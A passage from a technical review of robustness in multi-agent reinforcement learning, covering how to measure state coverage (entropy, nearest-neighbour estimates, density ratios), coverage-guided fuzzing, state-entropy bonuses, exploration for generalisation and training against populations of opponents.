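When a blocker flails about, the runner's task becomes easier and it should still run for the line, so a policy can handle this situation without ever having seen it. When a team-mate stops helping, however, the others have to do something different, and their policy may never have learned how.

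### Unfamiliar agents that know what they are doing

Random behaviour is also unusual among unfamiliar behaviours because it is incompetent. People and well-trained policies can be unfamiliar and still good at the task. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, looked for such partners. In a cooperative game, an ordinary adversary can ruin the score by refusing to help, which reveals no flaw in the victim. They therefore required the adversary to be rational, meaning its policy had to be a best response to at least one possible partner.

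They tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. A policy trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the rational adversary. The policy had learned a pattern in which the cooks move around each other clockwise, but the adversary went counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. Going counterclockwise is sensible with a partner who does the same, so the policy failed because its training experience was too narrow. It took an attacker to find this weakness, but any partner who goes counterclockwise could trigger it by accident.

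Kim and colleagues found that competent but unfamiliar opponents can cause large failures even when nobody has optimised them against the team. They varied the opponents' strategy and starting distance, trained teams on ten combinations and tested them on five others. Teams trained with MAPPO won 54% of games on the training combinations and 20% on the new ones. Any extra difficulty in the new combinations can't explain the whole gap, because a team trained on the same ten combinations with Kim and colleagues' own method won 55% of games on the new ones.

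What counts as unfamiliar also depends on the kind of disturbance. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on tasks such as controlling traffic lights and robot hands. MADDPG, a learning algorithm that adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, coped better with disturbed actions at test time than two PPO-based algorithms did. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the noise in training, which fits the idea that practice with a disturbance protects against it. The protection was narrow, though, as the two PPO-based algorithms did better when the noise was in the agents' observations. A policy that withstood small disturbances to every agent could also fail when a larger one hit a single agent.

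## How is coverage of states measured?

Lim and Soh compared their two walkers by eye, using heat maps of where each had spent its time. The maps show that one walker ranged more widely, but not by how much, or whether the training data included the states that an attacker would choose. Several measures quantify coverage, but those that are easy to compute miss gaps that an attacker could use, and the more demanding ones need either a lot of data or advance knowledge of the attack.

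A made-up example shows where they differ. A walker moves around a room of 100 equal cells. It spends 91% of its time in 10 of them and 9% in the other 90, split evenly within each group, so each common cell gets 9.1% of the time and each rare cell gets 0.1%.

### Counting cells

The simplest measure is

share of cells visited = cells entered at least once / all cells

The walker scores 100%, the same as one that spreads its time evenly over the room, because one visit to a cell counts as much as a thousand. A heat map shows how often the walker visits each cell, but only in two dimensions at a time, and on many colour scales a cell where it spends 0.1% of its time looks empty.

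The score also depends on the size of the cells. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which presents a method for finding situations that make a policy crash, divides the range of each number in the state into 5, 10 or 100 bins and measures coverage for each choice. Suppose we do the same for Lim and Soh's robot. Ten of its twelve inputs are coordinates and the other two can only be 0 or 1, so 5 bins per coordinate give 5¹⁰ × 4, or about 39 million cells. The robot trained for 800,000 steps, so it can have visited at most about 2% of them. With 10 bins per coordinate, the same data can cover at most 0.002%. These limits are the same for both walkers. Many of the cells are also impossible to reach, such as those with the person on the robot's side of the road, so it's unclear what score would count as full coverage.

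### The effective number of states

Entropy measures how evenly a walker spreads its time. If d(s) is the share of time spent in state s, the entropy of the visitation distribution is

H(d) = −Σ_s d(s) ln d(s)

This is 0 for a walker that never leaves one state, and ln S for one that divides its time evenly among S states. Its exponential, e^H, is easier to interpret. It is the number of states that a perfectly even walker would need to have the same entropy, and we can call it the effective number of states. For the walker in the example,

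H = −0.91 · ln 0.091 − 0.09 · ln 0.001 ≈ 2.18 + 0.62 = 2.80

and e^H is about 16.5. The walker has visited all 100 cells, but its data are about as varied as if it had divided its time evenly among 16 or 17.

Entropy is an average, so it can be high even when the agent never visits some cells. Suppose a second walker spends equal time in 99 cells and never enters the last one. It has 99 effective cells, far more than the first walker's 16.5, but a policy trained beside it has had no practice with someone in the last cell, and that one cell is enough for an attacker to exploit.

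Extra training can also lower the effective number. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding data should never lower a proper coverage measure, and criticises a variance-based measure because adding data can lower it. Entropy has the same defect. If a walker covers the 100 cells evenly and then spends an equally long time in one of them, its effective number drops from 100 to about 19, although it has visited every cell at least as often as before. Entropy depends on the share of time spent in each cell, but what a policy learns about a state may depend on the number of visits.

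Measured coverage also depends on whether episodes are pooled first. A walker that picks one of the room's four corners at the start of each episode and stays there has 4 effective cells over many episodes, but only 1 in each episode. *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration* (Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli, 2025) distinguishes the two figures. The single-episode average can never exceed the pooled figure. The pooled figure is usually the relevant one for training a victim, because one update can use many episodes. Each of Lim and Soh's PPO updates used 4,096 steps, or nearly 50 episodes of a skilled robot.

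### Entropy without cells

Coordinates are continuous, so any division into cells is arbitrary. Kozachenko and Leonenko proposed a way around this in 1987, based on distances between samples. Take n recorded states and measure the distance ρ from each one to its k-th nearest neighbour among the rest. Where the walker spends a lot of time, the samples crowd together and ρ is small. In D dimensions, a ball of radius ρ has volume c · ρ^D, where c is a known constant. It holds roughly k of the n samples, so the density there is about k / (n · c · ρ^D). The entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density:

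H ≈ (1/n) · Σ_i ln(n · c · ρ_i^D / k)

plus a small correction that depends on k. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) gives the derivation in full. For continuous states, e^H is an effective volume instead of an effective number.

The formula assumes that no two samples coincide. If two do, and k is 1, ρ is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. A robot that freezes while the person stands still in a corner produces identical samples, with the same twelve numbers at every step. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) uses nearest-neighbour distances to reward a policy for visiting varied states, and adds 1 to each distance before taking the logarithm. This keeps the reward finite, but the result is no longer strictly an entropy.

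The bigger problem is how much data the entropy estimate needs. Ashlag and colleagues explain that with n samples in D dimensions, its error shrinks as n^(−1/D), whereas the error in a policy's average return shrinks as n^(−1/2) whatever the dimension. Halving the entropy error therefore takes 2^D times as much data. That is 4 times as much in 2 dimensions, the same as for average return, but 4,096 times as much in 12 dimensions and about 17 million times as much in 24, the number of joint positions that a humanoid opponent adds to a victim's observation.

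Here n is the number of independent samples. Successive steps of one episode are nearly alike, so Ashlag and colleagues use one state from each episode in their analysis. Counted this way, 800,000 steps of a skilled robot give fewer than 10,000 samples.

The estimate can need less data when the density is smoother or the data has fewer intrinsic dimensions. Singh and Póczos (2016) proved in *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation* that the systematic part of the error shrinks as (k/n)^(β/D), where β describes how smoothly the density varies and D is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The figures above use β = 1. With β = 2, halving this error in 24 dimensions takes 4,096 times the data instead of 17 million times. D can also be lower than the number of inputs. For example, if a humanoid's joints always move together in a few patterns, its 24 joint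 positions may vary in only a handful of independent ways.

A better estimator would not help much, because the problem itself requires a lot of data. Jiao, Gao and Han (2017), in *The Nearest Neighbor Information Estimator is Adaptively Near Minimax Rate-Optimal*, proved that the nearest-neighbour method nearly achieves the best error rate any method can guarantee. For densities that meet a basic smoothness condition, *On the consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimate* (2021) gives that best rate as (n ln n)^(−1/(D+1)), which is nearly as slow in high dimensions. Someone who only wants to rank two walkers may need less data, since estimates made with the same method and the same n may share part of their error.

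### Distance from the training data

The measures so far describe a whole set of training data. To ask about one particular test state s, we can measure how far it is from the nearest training state:

δ(s) = min_i ‖s − x_i‖

where the x_i are the recorded training states. Engineers could compute this while a policy is running and treat a large distance as a warning. A related measure for image classifiers, called surprise adequacy, compares the network's internal activations on a test input with its activations on the training data.

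Like counting cells, distance doesn't show how often a state was visited, because one visit is enough to bring it to zero. In the example room, δ is zero for every cell, including the 90 that the walker hardly used. If a robot had met a person in the far corner only once, δ would still be zero there.

High dimensions create the opposite problem, because points are usually far apart. If we scatter 800,000 samples evenly over a square, a new point typically lies within a thousandth of the square's width of the nearest sample. In a 12-dimensional cube with the same number of samples, the typical distance is about a third of the cube's width. A large δ is therefore normal in high dimensions and not much use as a warning.

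### The density ratio

The density ratio compares how often a state comes up at test with how often it came up in training:

w(s) = d_test(s) / d_train(s)

An attacker who stands in one rare cell of the example room for a whole episode raises that cell's share of the time from 0.1% in training to 100%, a ratio of 1,000. If the walker had covered the room evenly in training, the cell would have had 1% of the time and the ratio would be 100. No walking pattern could guarantee a lower ratio, because at least one of the 100 cells must get 1% of the time or less. The largest ratio that any allowed opponent can produce is called the concentrability coefficient, and it appears in bounds on how much a policy can lose.

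| Walker used in training | Cells visited | Effective number of cells | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all 100 cells | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 91% in 10 cells, 9% in the other 90 | 100% | 16.5 | 1,000 |
| Even over 99 cells, never in the last | 99% | 99 | Infinite |

The last two rows swap order when ranked by density ratio instead of effective number. The density ratio is more relevant for worst-case losses because an adversary picks the state.

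We can make a rough estimate for the box task, again assuming an open grid. The region here is everywhere at least 31 step lengths from where the person starts. An adversary that walks straight there and freezes the robot spends 469 of the 500 steps in the region, or 94% of the episode. In a skilled robot's 86-step episodes, a random walker spends less than a millionth of the time there, so the ratio of the adversary's share to the walker's is above 900,000. A natural walker spends about 10% to 15% of the time there, which gives a ratio below 10. Early in training, the robot's episodes were longer and gave the random walker more time to stray, so its ratio over all of training was much lower than 900,000.

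A drawback is that nobody knows d_test until the attack happens. The largest ratio also depends on the rarest states, for which there is the least data. Among 10,000 independent samples, a state with a share of 0.1% turns up about 10 times, give or take 3, so the estimated ratio for an attacker who stays there could easily be 770 or 1,400 instead of 1,000. If a state never turns up, we can only conclude that its share is probably below 0.03%, so the ratio is probably above 3,300 and might be infinite.

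A high ratio doesn't prove that the policy will fail, either. The runner in You Shall Not Pass, for example, coped well with a limp opponent.

### One agent's heat map says little about joint states

All these measures can be applied to one agent's position or to the joint state, and the results can be very different. Suppose a robot and a person each have 100 cells on their own side of a road, and each visits them all equally often, so both heat maps are flat. There are 10,000 possible pairs of positions, and if the two move independently, the data cover all of them evenly. But if the person always stands directly opposite the robot, only 100 pairs occur. The data then never include the robot at one end of the road with the person at the other, and this gap doesn't show in either heat map.

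Zamboni and colleagues relate the entropies of the joint state and of the individual agents' states. For two agents, their result implies

max(H₁, H₂) ≤ H_joint ≤ H₁ + H₂

The effective number of joint states is therefore at least the larger of the two individual numbers and at most their product. In the road example, it could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, and the heat maps can't narrow that range. Plotting both agents on one map doesn't help, because that only averages their separate maps.

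Lim and Soh's heat maps show the person's position, which is 2 of the 12 numbers that the robot observes. The person's and robot's positions may not be independent in the data, even though the walkers ignored the robot. The random walker strayed far mainly early in training, when the robot was still unskilled, so the data can include many steps with a distant person and many steps of competent loading but hardly any with both.

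Joint states get harder to cover with each added agent. If each agent can occupy any of 100 cells, three agents have a million joint positions and five have ten billion. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) cites this growth as one reason distance-based entropy estimates lose accuracy for teams.

A compromise is to cover every combination of a few features instead of every combination of all of them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues describe such a measure for image networks, which uses features learned by a second network, and report that it correlates strongly with finding faults. In the box task, the ten coordinates form 45 pairs, and 10 bins per coordinate give only 4,500 cells to cover. But a pair of coordinates can't specify "the robot is here and the person is there", which takes four coordinates. Covering every set of four requires covering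 2.1 million cells.

### The choice of features decides the answer

To measure coverage, we first have to choose which numbers describe a state and how to scale them. If we include the time since the episode began, every step of an episode becomes a new state, even if nothing moves. A robot trained beside a motionless person may appear to have excellent coverage if we leave out the person's position.

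Leaving out irrelevant features lowers D, which makes entropy easier to estimate. For one set of experiments in a grid world, Ashlag and colleagues computed entropy from only the agent's position and direction. The relevant features are those that affect what the trained policy does, and these can differ from the features that matter for the task. In the box task, the person's position is irrelevant to loading boxes, but an engineer who dropped it for that reason would have left out the feature that the adversaries used.

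One could instead measure distances between the network's internal activations, since these reflect what the policy responds to. Gleave and colleagues did roughly this with their Gaussian mixture in 2019. But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out that two images that look the same to a person can produce very different activations, and images that look different can produce similar ones. One set of test images may therefore be more varied than another as judged by a person, but less varied as measured by activations. Activations also change as the network trains, so the same states can produce varied activations in one version of a policy and similar ones in the next.

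### Does covering a network's neurons make it robust?

Software testers have had a similar idea for a long time. They run a program on many inputs and check what share of its code the tests have executed, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line that never runs. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a version for neural networks:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one input / all neurons

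Researchers hoped that testing and then retraining a network on inputs with high neuron coverage, meaning inputs that together activate a large share of its neurons, would make it more robust. In *DeepXplore*, a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. But in experiments cited by *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), just 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%. Neuron coverage also ignores which neurons are active together, because it treats each neuron separately, much as a heat map treats each agent separately.

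In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether higher coverage goes with greater robustness in 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 classifiers, then retrained each one three times, using images produced by a different attack each time. They compared eight coverage measures with two measures of how well a network withstands small changes to an image. Neuron coverage had a rank correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with one robustness measure and no significant correlation with the other. On this evidence, networks with higher neuron coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. Retraining that raised coverage did not reliably raise robustness either.

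Harel-Canada and colleagues also questioned whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports their finding that considering it led to fewer test inputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues give a general reason not to expect a close link between coverage and the number of faults found. A test set made up entirely of rare, difficult cases may reveal many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour uncovered.

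These results are only indirect evidence about control policies. They come from classifiers, and the attacks changed pixels directly, which the person in the box task can't do. They also measure coverage of neurons, which may be high for a policy even when coverage of its states is low. They do show that a plausible coverage score can rise without any gain in robustness.

### Coverage in tests of control policies

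Some fuzzing methods for control policies measure coverage of states. Fuzzing means generating many starting situations, altering them at random and watching for failures. One such method, MDPFuzz, keeps a situation for further alteration if it lowers the policy's reward or leads to a sequence of states that is unlikely under a Gaussian mixture model. The 2022 paper on MDPFuzz reported that the coverage rule helped it find more failures.

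In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024), Mazouni, Gotlieb and their colleagues found serious bugs in the original code, rewrote the method and compared it with a version that had no coverage rule. The simpler version found at least as many failures in all seven tasks, including 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33% more in a driving simulator. Both versions ran the same number of tests, so the time spent computing coverage can't explain the difference.

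In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) gave six methods 12 hours each to make a simulated two-legged robot fall over. SeqDivFuzz, which is guided by state coverage, found 97 different crashes on average, whereas random testing found 8,026. Time explains much of this gap. SeqDivFuzz ran only about 7,400 tests, because it spends a long time computing coverage and ran out of situations to alter within eight hours, while random testing ran about 445,000. Their crash rates per test were fairly close, at 1.3% for SeqDivFuzz and 1.8% for random testing.

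Kang and colleagues then retrained the robot's policy on the crashes each method had found, using the same amount of crash data every time, and ran all six methods again on each retrained policy. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes made the policy harder to crash for every method, with reductions of 2% to 79.5% in the number of crashes. So coverage was a poor guide for finding many failures quickly, but the few found this way were unusually useful as training data.

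That fits the idea that varied experience makes a policy more robust, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one task, and the retrained policy failed as often as before on 1,000 random starting situations. CureFuzz, the method from *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, also searches for novelty, yet random testing found 48% more crashes after retraining on the crashes CureFuzz had found.

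How varied SeqDivFuzz's crashes were depends on the features used to compare them. Kang and colleagues clustered each method's crashes by starting situation and, separately, by the path the robot took before it fell. SeqDivFuzz had the most varied crashes by starting situation, with an average of 8 clusters against 2 for every other method, though its figure varied widely between runs. It tied for the least varied by path, with 2 clusters against about 16 for random testing. The path figure may be low because SeqDivFuzz had only 97 crashes to group. Still, someone judging the crashes by path would have expected them to be among the least useful for retraining.

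## Does a policy that explores more states itself become more robust?

In the box task, the extra variety in training came from the person's walk. A learner can also widen its own training data by trying more routes and visiting more states. This helps prepare the learner for a blocked path or a reward in a new place. It helps less with another agent, because exploring doesn't necessarily make that agent do anything new.

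### A bonus for visiting varied states

Ashlag and colleagues studied policies that earn a bonus for the entropy of the states they visit. Such a policy maximises

J(π) = Σ_s d(s) r(s) + α · H(d)

where d is the visitation distribution, r(s) is the policy's average reward in state s, and α sets how much entropy is worth. (Their d gives later steps less weight.) With α at 0, only the reward counts. With a larger α, a policy that knows several good routes gains by using all of them.

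They proved that this bonus is exactly equivalent to planning against an adversary who alters the rewards. The adversary knows how often the policy visits each of the S states and takes an amount cut(s) off the average reward there, within a budget ε:

α · ln[(1/S) · Σ_s exp(cut(s)/α)] ≤ ε

It does the most damage with

cut(s) = ε + α · ln(S · d(s))

so it takes most from the states where the policy spends most of its time. In rarely visited states the cut can be negative. The adversary then raises the reward there, which frees some of its budget for cuts elsewhere. The policy is left with

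worst-case reward = Σ_s d(s) r(s) − ε − α · (ln S − H(d))

Since ε and ln S are the same for every policy, the policy with the best worst case is the one that maximises J.

The loss is ε + α · ln(S/N), where N = e^H is the effective number of states. The uneven walker in the 100-cell room had an effective number of 16.5, so a policy that moved the same way would lose ε + 1.8α, while one that visited all the cells evenly would lose only ε.

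α also determines which adversary the policy is robust to. When α is close to 0, the adversary can cut at most about ε from any one state. When α is very large, only the average cut across all states must stay within ε, so the adversary can concentrate its cuts on a few states.

### Random actions along one path

Many learning algorithms already use a different bonus, policy entropy, which rewards choosing actions more randomly in each state. Ashlag and colleagues argue that this bonus typically spreads the randomness along a single dominant path.

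For example, an agent might come to a fork from which two equally good routes lead to the goal, each ten steps long. If it tosses a coin instead of always going left, its policy entropy rises by ln 2 at that step, which averages to 0.06 per step over the episode. Its state entropy rises by 0.63, because the coin toss decides which states it visits for the next ten steps. Rewarding policy entropy therefore gives the agent much less incentive to use both routes than rewarding state entropy does.

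Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that policy entropy also provides some robustness. With an entropy bonus, the training objective exactly equals the worst-case return over one set of changed rewards. It also gives a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of changed transition probabilities, provided the learner maximises a more pessimistic reward based on the logarithm of the original. This second set includes more changes when the policy is more random. They stress that the protection appears only when entropy has a fairly large weight.

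In the experiments in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), policies trained with more weight on policy entropy generally withstood disturbances better, but they also became more cautious, and some agents learned to stand still.

### Walls, scattered obstacles and a blocked puck

Ashlag and colleagues compared the two bonuses in an empty 8-by-8 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right. They trained policies with no bonus, with policy entropy, and with state entropy plus some policy entropy to keep training stable. They gave each bonus the largest weight that reduced ordinary performance by less than 5%. They trained each version with 25 random seeds and tested each policy for 200 episodes in modified grids.

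When a wall six cells long blocked the way, the policies with state entropy reached the goal clearly more often than the others. They also did best when the goal moved to a random cell, particularly one far from its usual place. When the researchers scattered seven single-cell obstacles, both bonuses helped and policy entropy had a slight edge. A small random detour can get an agent around a single cell but rarely around a long wall.

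In a second task, a simulated robot arm pushes a puck to a target, and the researchers put an obstacle on the direct route. The bonus depended only on the entropy of the puck's position. Rewarding state entropy again gave much better results than rewarding policy entropy or using no bonus. The success rate rose with α up to a point and then levelled off.

In a similar earlier test by Eysenbach and Levine, a policy trained with policy entropy often got the puck past the obstacle, while an ordinary policy almost always hit it. Ashlag and colleagues' 5% limit may have kept the weight on policy entropy too low to show the same benefit.

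The state-entropy policies had also trained with policy entropy, so some of their advantage might have come from the combination. To check, Ashlag and colleagues trained one of them for another 2 million steps with state entropy alone. Its actions became much less random, but it performed about as well on the changed task as before.

Eysenbach and Levine explain that a policy that takes many routes can succeed because some of them happen to miss the obstacle. If a policy uses m routes equally often and an obstacle blocks one, the policy still succeeds in 1 − 1/m of its episodes, or 80% with five routes. This is true even if an attacker studies the frozen policy before choosing which route to block, since no route is a better target than another. An attacker that can watch the agent and move during the episode is more dangerous because it may be able to block whichever route the agent takes.

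### An advantage that needs many episodes

The benefit of state entropy depends on how many episodes are used to estimate it. For the puck task, Ashlag and colleagues always trained on batches of 32 episodes, but they divided the batches into groups of different sizes and computed the entropy separately within each group. With only four episodes per group, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy when the obstacle was present. Performance without the obstacle hardly changed, so testing only the ordinary task would not reveal the loss.

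One reason is that state entropy takes more data to estimate than average return does. Another is that rewarding entropy within a single episode encourages the wrong behaviour, because this entropy is highest when the agent visits as many different cells as it can before the episode ends. In a grid with two rows and six columns, the agent does this by taking the longest route to the goal, and it can take the same route in every episode. It then has only one path, which a single obstacle can block.

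### Limits of the entropy bonus

Adding a wall changes which states can follow which others, so it changes the dynamics. Ashlag and colleagues proved that no bonus of this kind can fully account for such changes.

Let Ω(π, P) be any bonus that depends only on the policy π and the normal dynamics P, as both kinds of entropy do. Suppose that the ordinary reward plus Ω always equalled the worst-case reward over some set of changed dynamics. Now take a task that pays the same reward c at every step. Whatever happens to the dynamics, the average reward is still c, so

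c = c + Ω(π, P)

and Ω is 0. The argument works for every policy and every P, so the bonus would have to be 0 everywhere. A bonus that matches the worst case must therefore depend on the reward as well.

A bonus can still give a lower bound. For positive rewards, Ashlag and colleagues proved that

worst-case reward ≥ exp[average of ln r − α · (ln S − H(d)) − ε]

where the average is over the policy's normal visits. If d′ is the visitation distribution after the change, the bound covers all changed dynamics for which

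α · ln[(1/S) · Σ_s (d(s)/d′(s))^(1/α)] ≤ ε

Higher state entropy raises the bound, but the bound doesn't explain the results in the grid with the long wall. The reward in that grid is 0 everywhere except at the goal. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the bound is 0, which any policy satisfies. The wall also occupies cells that the policy used to visit. In those cells d′ is 0 and the ratio d/d′ is infinite, so the bound doesn't cover this change. The evidence that state entropy helps with walls is therefore experimental.

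The entropy bonus can also make unlucky episodes much worse. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 10, while a risky one gives −1,000 one time in ten and 122.2 otherwise, for an average of 9.98. A policy that maximises reward alone always takes the safe action. If the entropy bonus is large compared with the 0.02 difference in average reward, the policy takes each action about half the time, and one episode in 20 ends at −1,000. The average over the worst 5% of episodes falls from 10 to −1,000. We could make the rare loss arbitrarily large and raise the risky action's other reward to compensate. Ashlag and colleagues proved in this way that, for any positive α, there are tasks in which either kind of entropy worsens bad-case returns by any chosen amount.

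### Another agent is part of the dynamics

These limits apply to other agents because another agent affects the learner through the dynamics, just as the frozen robot affects its attacker. When the other agent changes its policy, the learner's transition probabilities change, even though the rules of the game don't. The constant-reward proof works for any set of changed dynamics, including those that other agents can produce, so no entropy bonus can equal a policy's worst-case return against other agents.

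The lower bound still holds for other agents, but it is weak against an adversary that keeps the game in unfamiliar states. Such an adversary makes the usual states rare, so d/d′ becomes large in those states. The bound covers this adversary only if ε is large, and the guaranteed reward shrinks in proportion to e^(−ε).

The learner's exploration may also fail to produce the data it needs. In Lim and Soh's task, the person walks at random regardless of what the robot does, so the robot can't send them to a far corner by moving differently.

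### Data gathered without a task

Exploration can also produce a dataset that other policies learn from later. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed set of recorded steps and can't collect more. The tutorial *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls coverage the central challenge of this setting. If the data never include some states that the best policy visits, the concentrability coefficient is infinite, and without further assumptions no method is guaranteed to improve on the policy that collected the data.

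In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) had agents explore by controlling simulated robots for a million steps with no task. They then labelled every recorded step with the reward for a particular task and trained a new policy on the labelled data alone. They compared nine ways of exploring and five learning algorithms.

On four tasks for a two-legged walker (standing, walking, running and flipping), policies trained on exploratory data performed 106% better on average than policies trained on data from an agent that had been learning to stand. That agent's data worked well for standing but poorly for the other tasks. Adding a little exploratory data was often enough. On new tasks, a dataset that was 25% exploratory gave nearly the same results as one that was entirely exploratory.

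More exploration didn't always produce better data. When a robot arm had to reach a target, purely random actions gave better data than any of the eight more sophisticated methods, which sent the arm to useless positions outside its workspace. In a running task with a simulated cheetah, the learned policies still fell well short of the best possible one, probably because the exploration data included too little fast running.

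Later work has looked for more efficient ways to explore. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) compares kinds of random noise for collecting navigation data in simulation. One hour of data from the best kind gave about the same success rate as three hours from another. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that an explorer may discover many states during training but end up with a policy that visits only a few. Its method minimises Σ_s d(s)², the chance that the agent is in the same state at two randomly chosen moments. In simple navigation tasks, the method covered states more evenly than standard methods and gave a better starting point for learning to reach a goal.

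*World Action Planner* (2026) uses a theoretical guarantee for this approach that Jin and colleagues proved in 2020. In a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, a planner can get within ε of the best return for every possible reward at once after roughly H⁵S²A/ε² episodes of suitable exploration, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of tasks makes no difference, because exploration teaches the planner the dynamics, which all the tasks share. An opponent that changes its behaviour changes those dynamics, so the guarantee no longer applies. Yarats and colleagues changed only the reward between collecting the data and testing, so their results show that exploration prepares a learner for new tasks in the same environment.

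### Practice away from the usual route

Exploration can also help a policy cope with new starting points and new levels of a game. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 5-by-5 grid. In training, the agent started in one corner and the goal was at the other end of the same side. In the test, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. One learner occasionally took a random action, and another favoured actions it had seldom tried. Both quickly learned the best route from the training start. Over 100 runs, only the second reliably found the best route from the test start, because the first had too little practice away from that side of the grid.

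Jiang and colleagues suggest that exploration helps in larger games for the same reason. In a new level, an agent often drifts into states that were rare in training, and it can recover if it has explored them. An adversary also leads its victim into rare states, but it picks the most harmful ones.

EDE, a method built for these games, sends the agent to states where several networks disagree about the likely return. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, its median score was almost three times that of the algorithm it builds on. In Crafter, a survival game, changing only the exploration method of an existing algorithm raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%. Repeating each random action for several steps, as the natural walk does, improved the Procgen results only slightly.

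Exploration can also help, for less obvious reasons, in situations that the agent could never have reached in training, such as a level with a new background colour. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, explain this with four small training tasks, each with its own background colour and starting point. On the best routes, the colour alone predicts the right action, so a policy may learn to respond to the colour instead of the agent's position. If the agent visits every position in every colour, the colour alone no longer predicts the right action. Policies trained with PPO alone solved the training tasks but often failed with a new colour. Policies that began each training episode with some random exploration did much better.

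The random walker's data in the box task may have a similar flaw, because almost all of the robot's skilled loading happened while the person was near the starting point.

On Procgen, Explore-Go made no clear difference in 11 of the 16 games, seemed to help in three and may have hurt in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent wasn't reaching interesting enough states.

The same group then found that visiting more states can even accompany worse performance. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) trained agents to find a goal in a grid of four rooms, with 200 layouts for training and another 200 for testing. Agents that kept exploring throughout training tried more combinations of state and action than agents trained with Explore-Go, but they did worse on the new layouts and estimated future return less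 accurately. An agent that is always exploring often leaves a state without seeing where the best action would have led. An Explore-Go agent explores for a while, then practises the task from wherever it has ended up, and trains only on that practice. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of accurate estimates from that of coverage, but it suggests that a policy needs practice at acting well in the states it visits.

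### Varying the dynamics in training

Other agents act through the dynamics, so a more direct remedy is to vary the dynamics during training. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, did this by changing a task's physics in the middle of training episodes. In one task, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, they varied the pole's length. They then tested the policies with fixed lengths, some outside the training range.

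Policies that could not observe the length scored 410 after training with it fixed within each episode, and 463 after training with the best schedule of changes. For a simulated racing car with a shifting load, the corresponding scores were 104 and 592. These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Mráz and Biedenkapp picked the best of many schedules by their test scores.

Mráz and Biedenkapp also checked whether the changing physics had led the policies to visit more states. They divided each of the four numbers that describe the cart and pole into 12 bins, giving 20,736 cells. Under every training method, the policies visited between 6.54% and 6.83% of the cells, with no significant differences, although the test scores did differ. A two-legged walking task gave the same result. They conclude that the improvement came from richer sequences of experience, not wider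 coverage.

However, their count leaves out the pole's length, which is what they varied. A cell that the policy visits with both a short pole and a long one counts only once. If we counted combinations of state and length, the changing schedules would probably show wider coverage. The same problem arises with other agents. A driver may need to brake for one pedestrian but not for another standing in the same place, and a count of positions would treat the two situations as one.

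## Does training against many opponents make a policy harder to exploit?

Other agents are part of the dynamics a policy faces, so the most direct way to vary those dynamics in training is to vary the opponents. Gleave and colleagues suggested this in 2019, after their retrained runner lost to new adversaries. Later experiments showed that training against more opponents can make a policy take longer to exploit, but attackers that kept training usually still learned to beat it. In some games, policies trained by plain self-play were no easier to exploit than those trained against a large pool of opponents.

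### Several opponents at once

Population training, in the form that Czempin and Gleave tested in 2022, starts with a protagonist, which is the policy to be made robust, and n opponents. The opponents all have the same kind of network and the same goal. They differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Freeze the protagonist and train each opponent against it.
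2. Freeze the opponents and train the protagonist against all of them.

Each opponent σ_i tries to make J(π, σ_i) as small as possible, while the protagonist tries to raise its average return:

(1/n) · Σ_i J(π, σ_i)

Researchers train a policy against many opponents in the hope that different opponents will find different weaknesses. Czempin and Gleave expected a new adversary to resemble one of the training opponents, because it learns in much the same way as they did.

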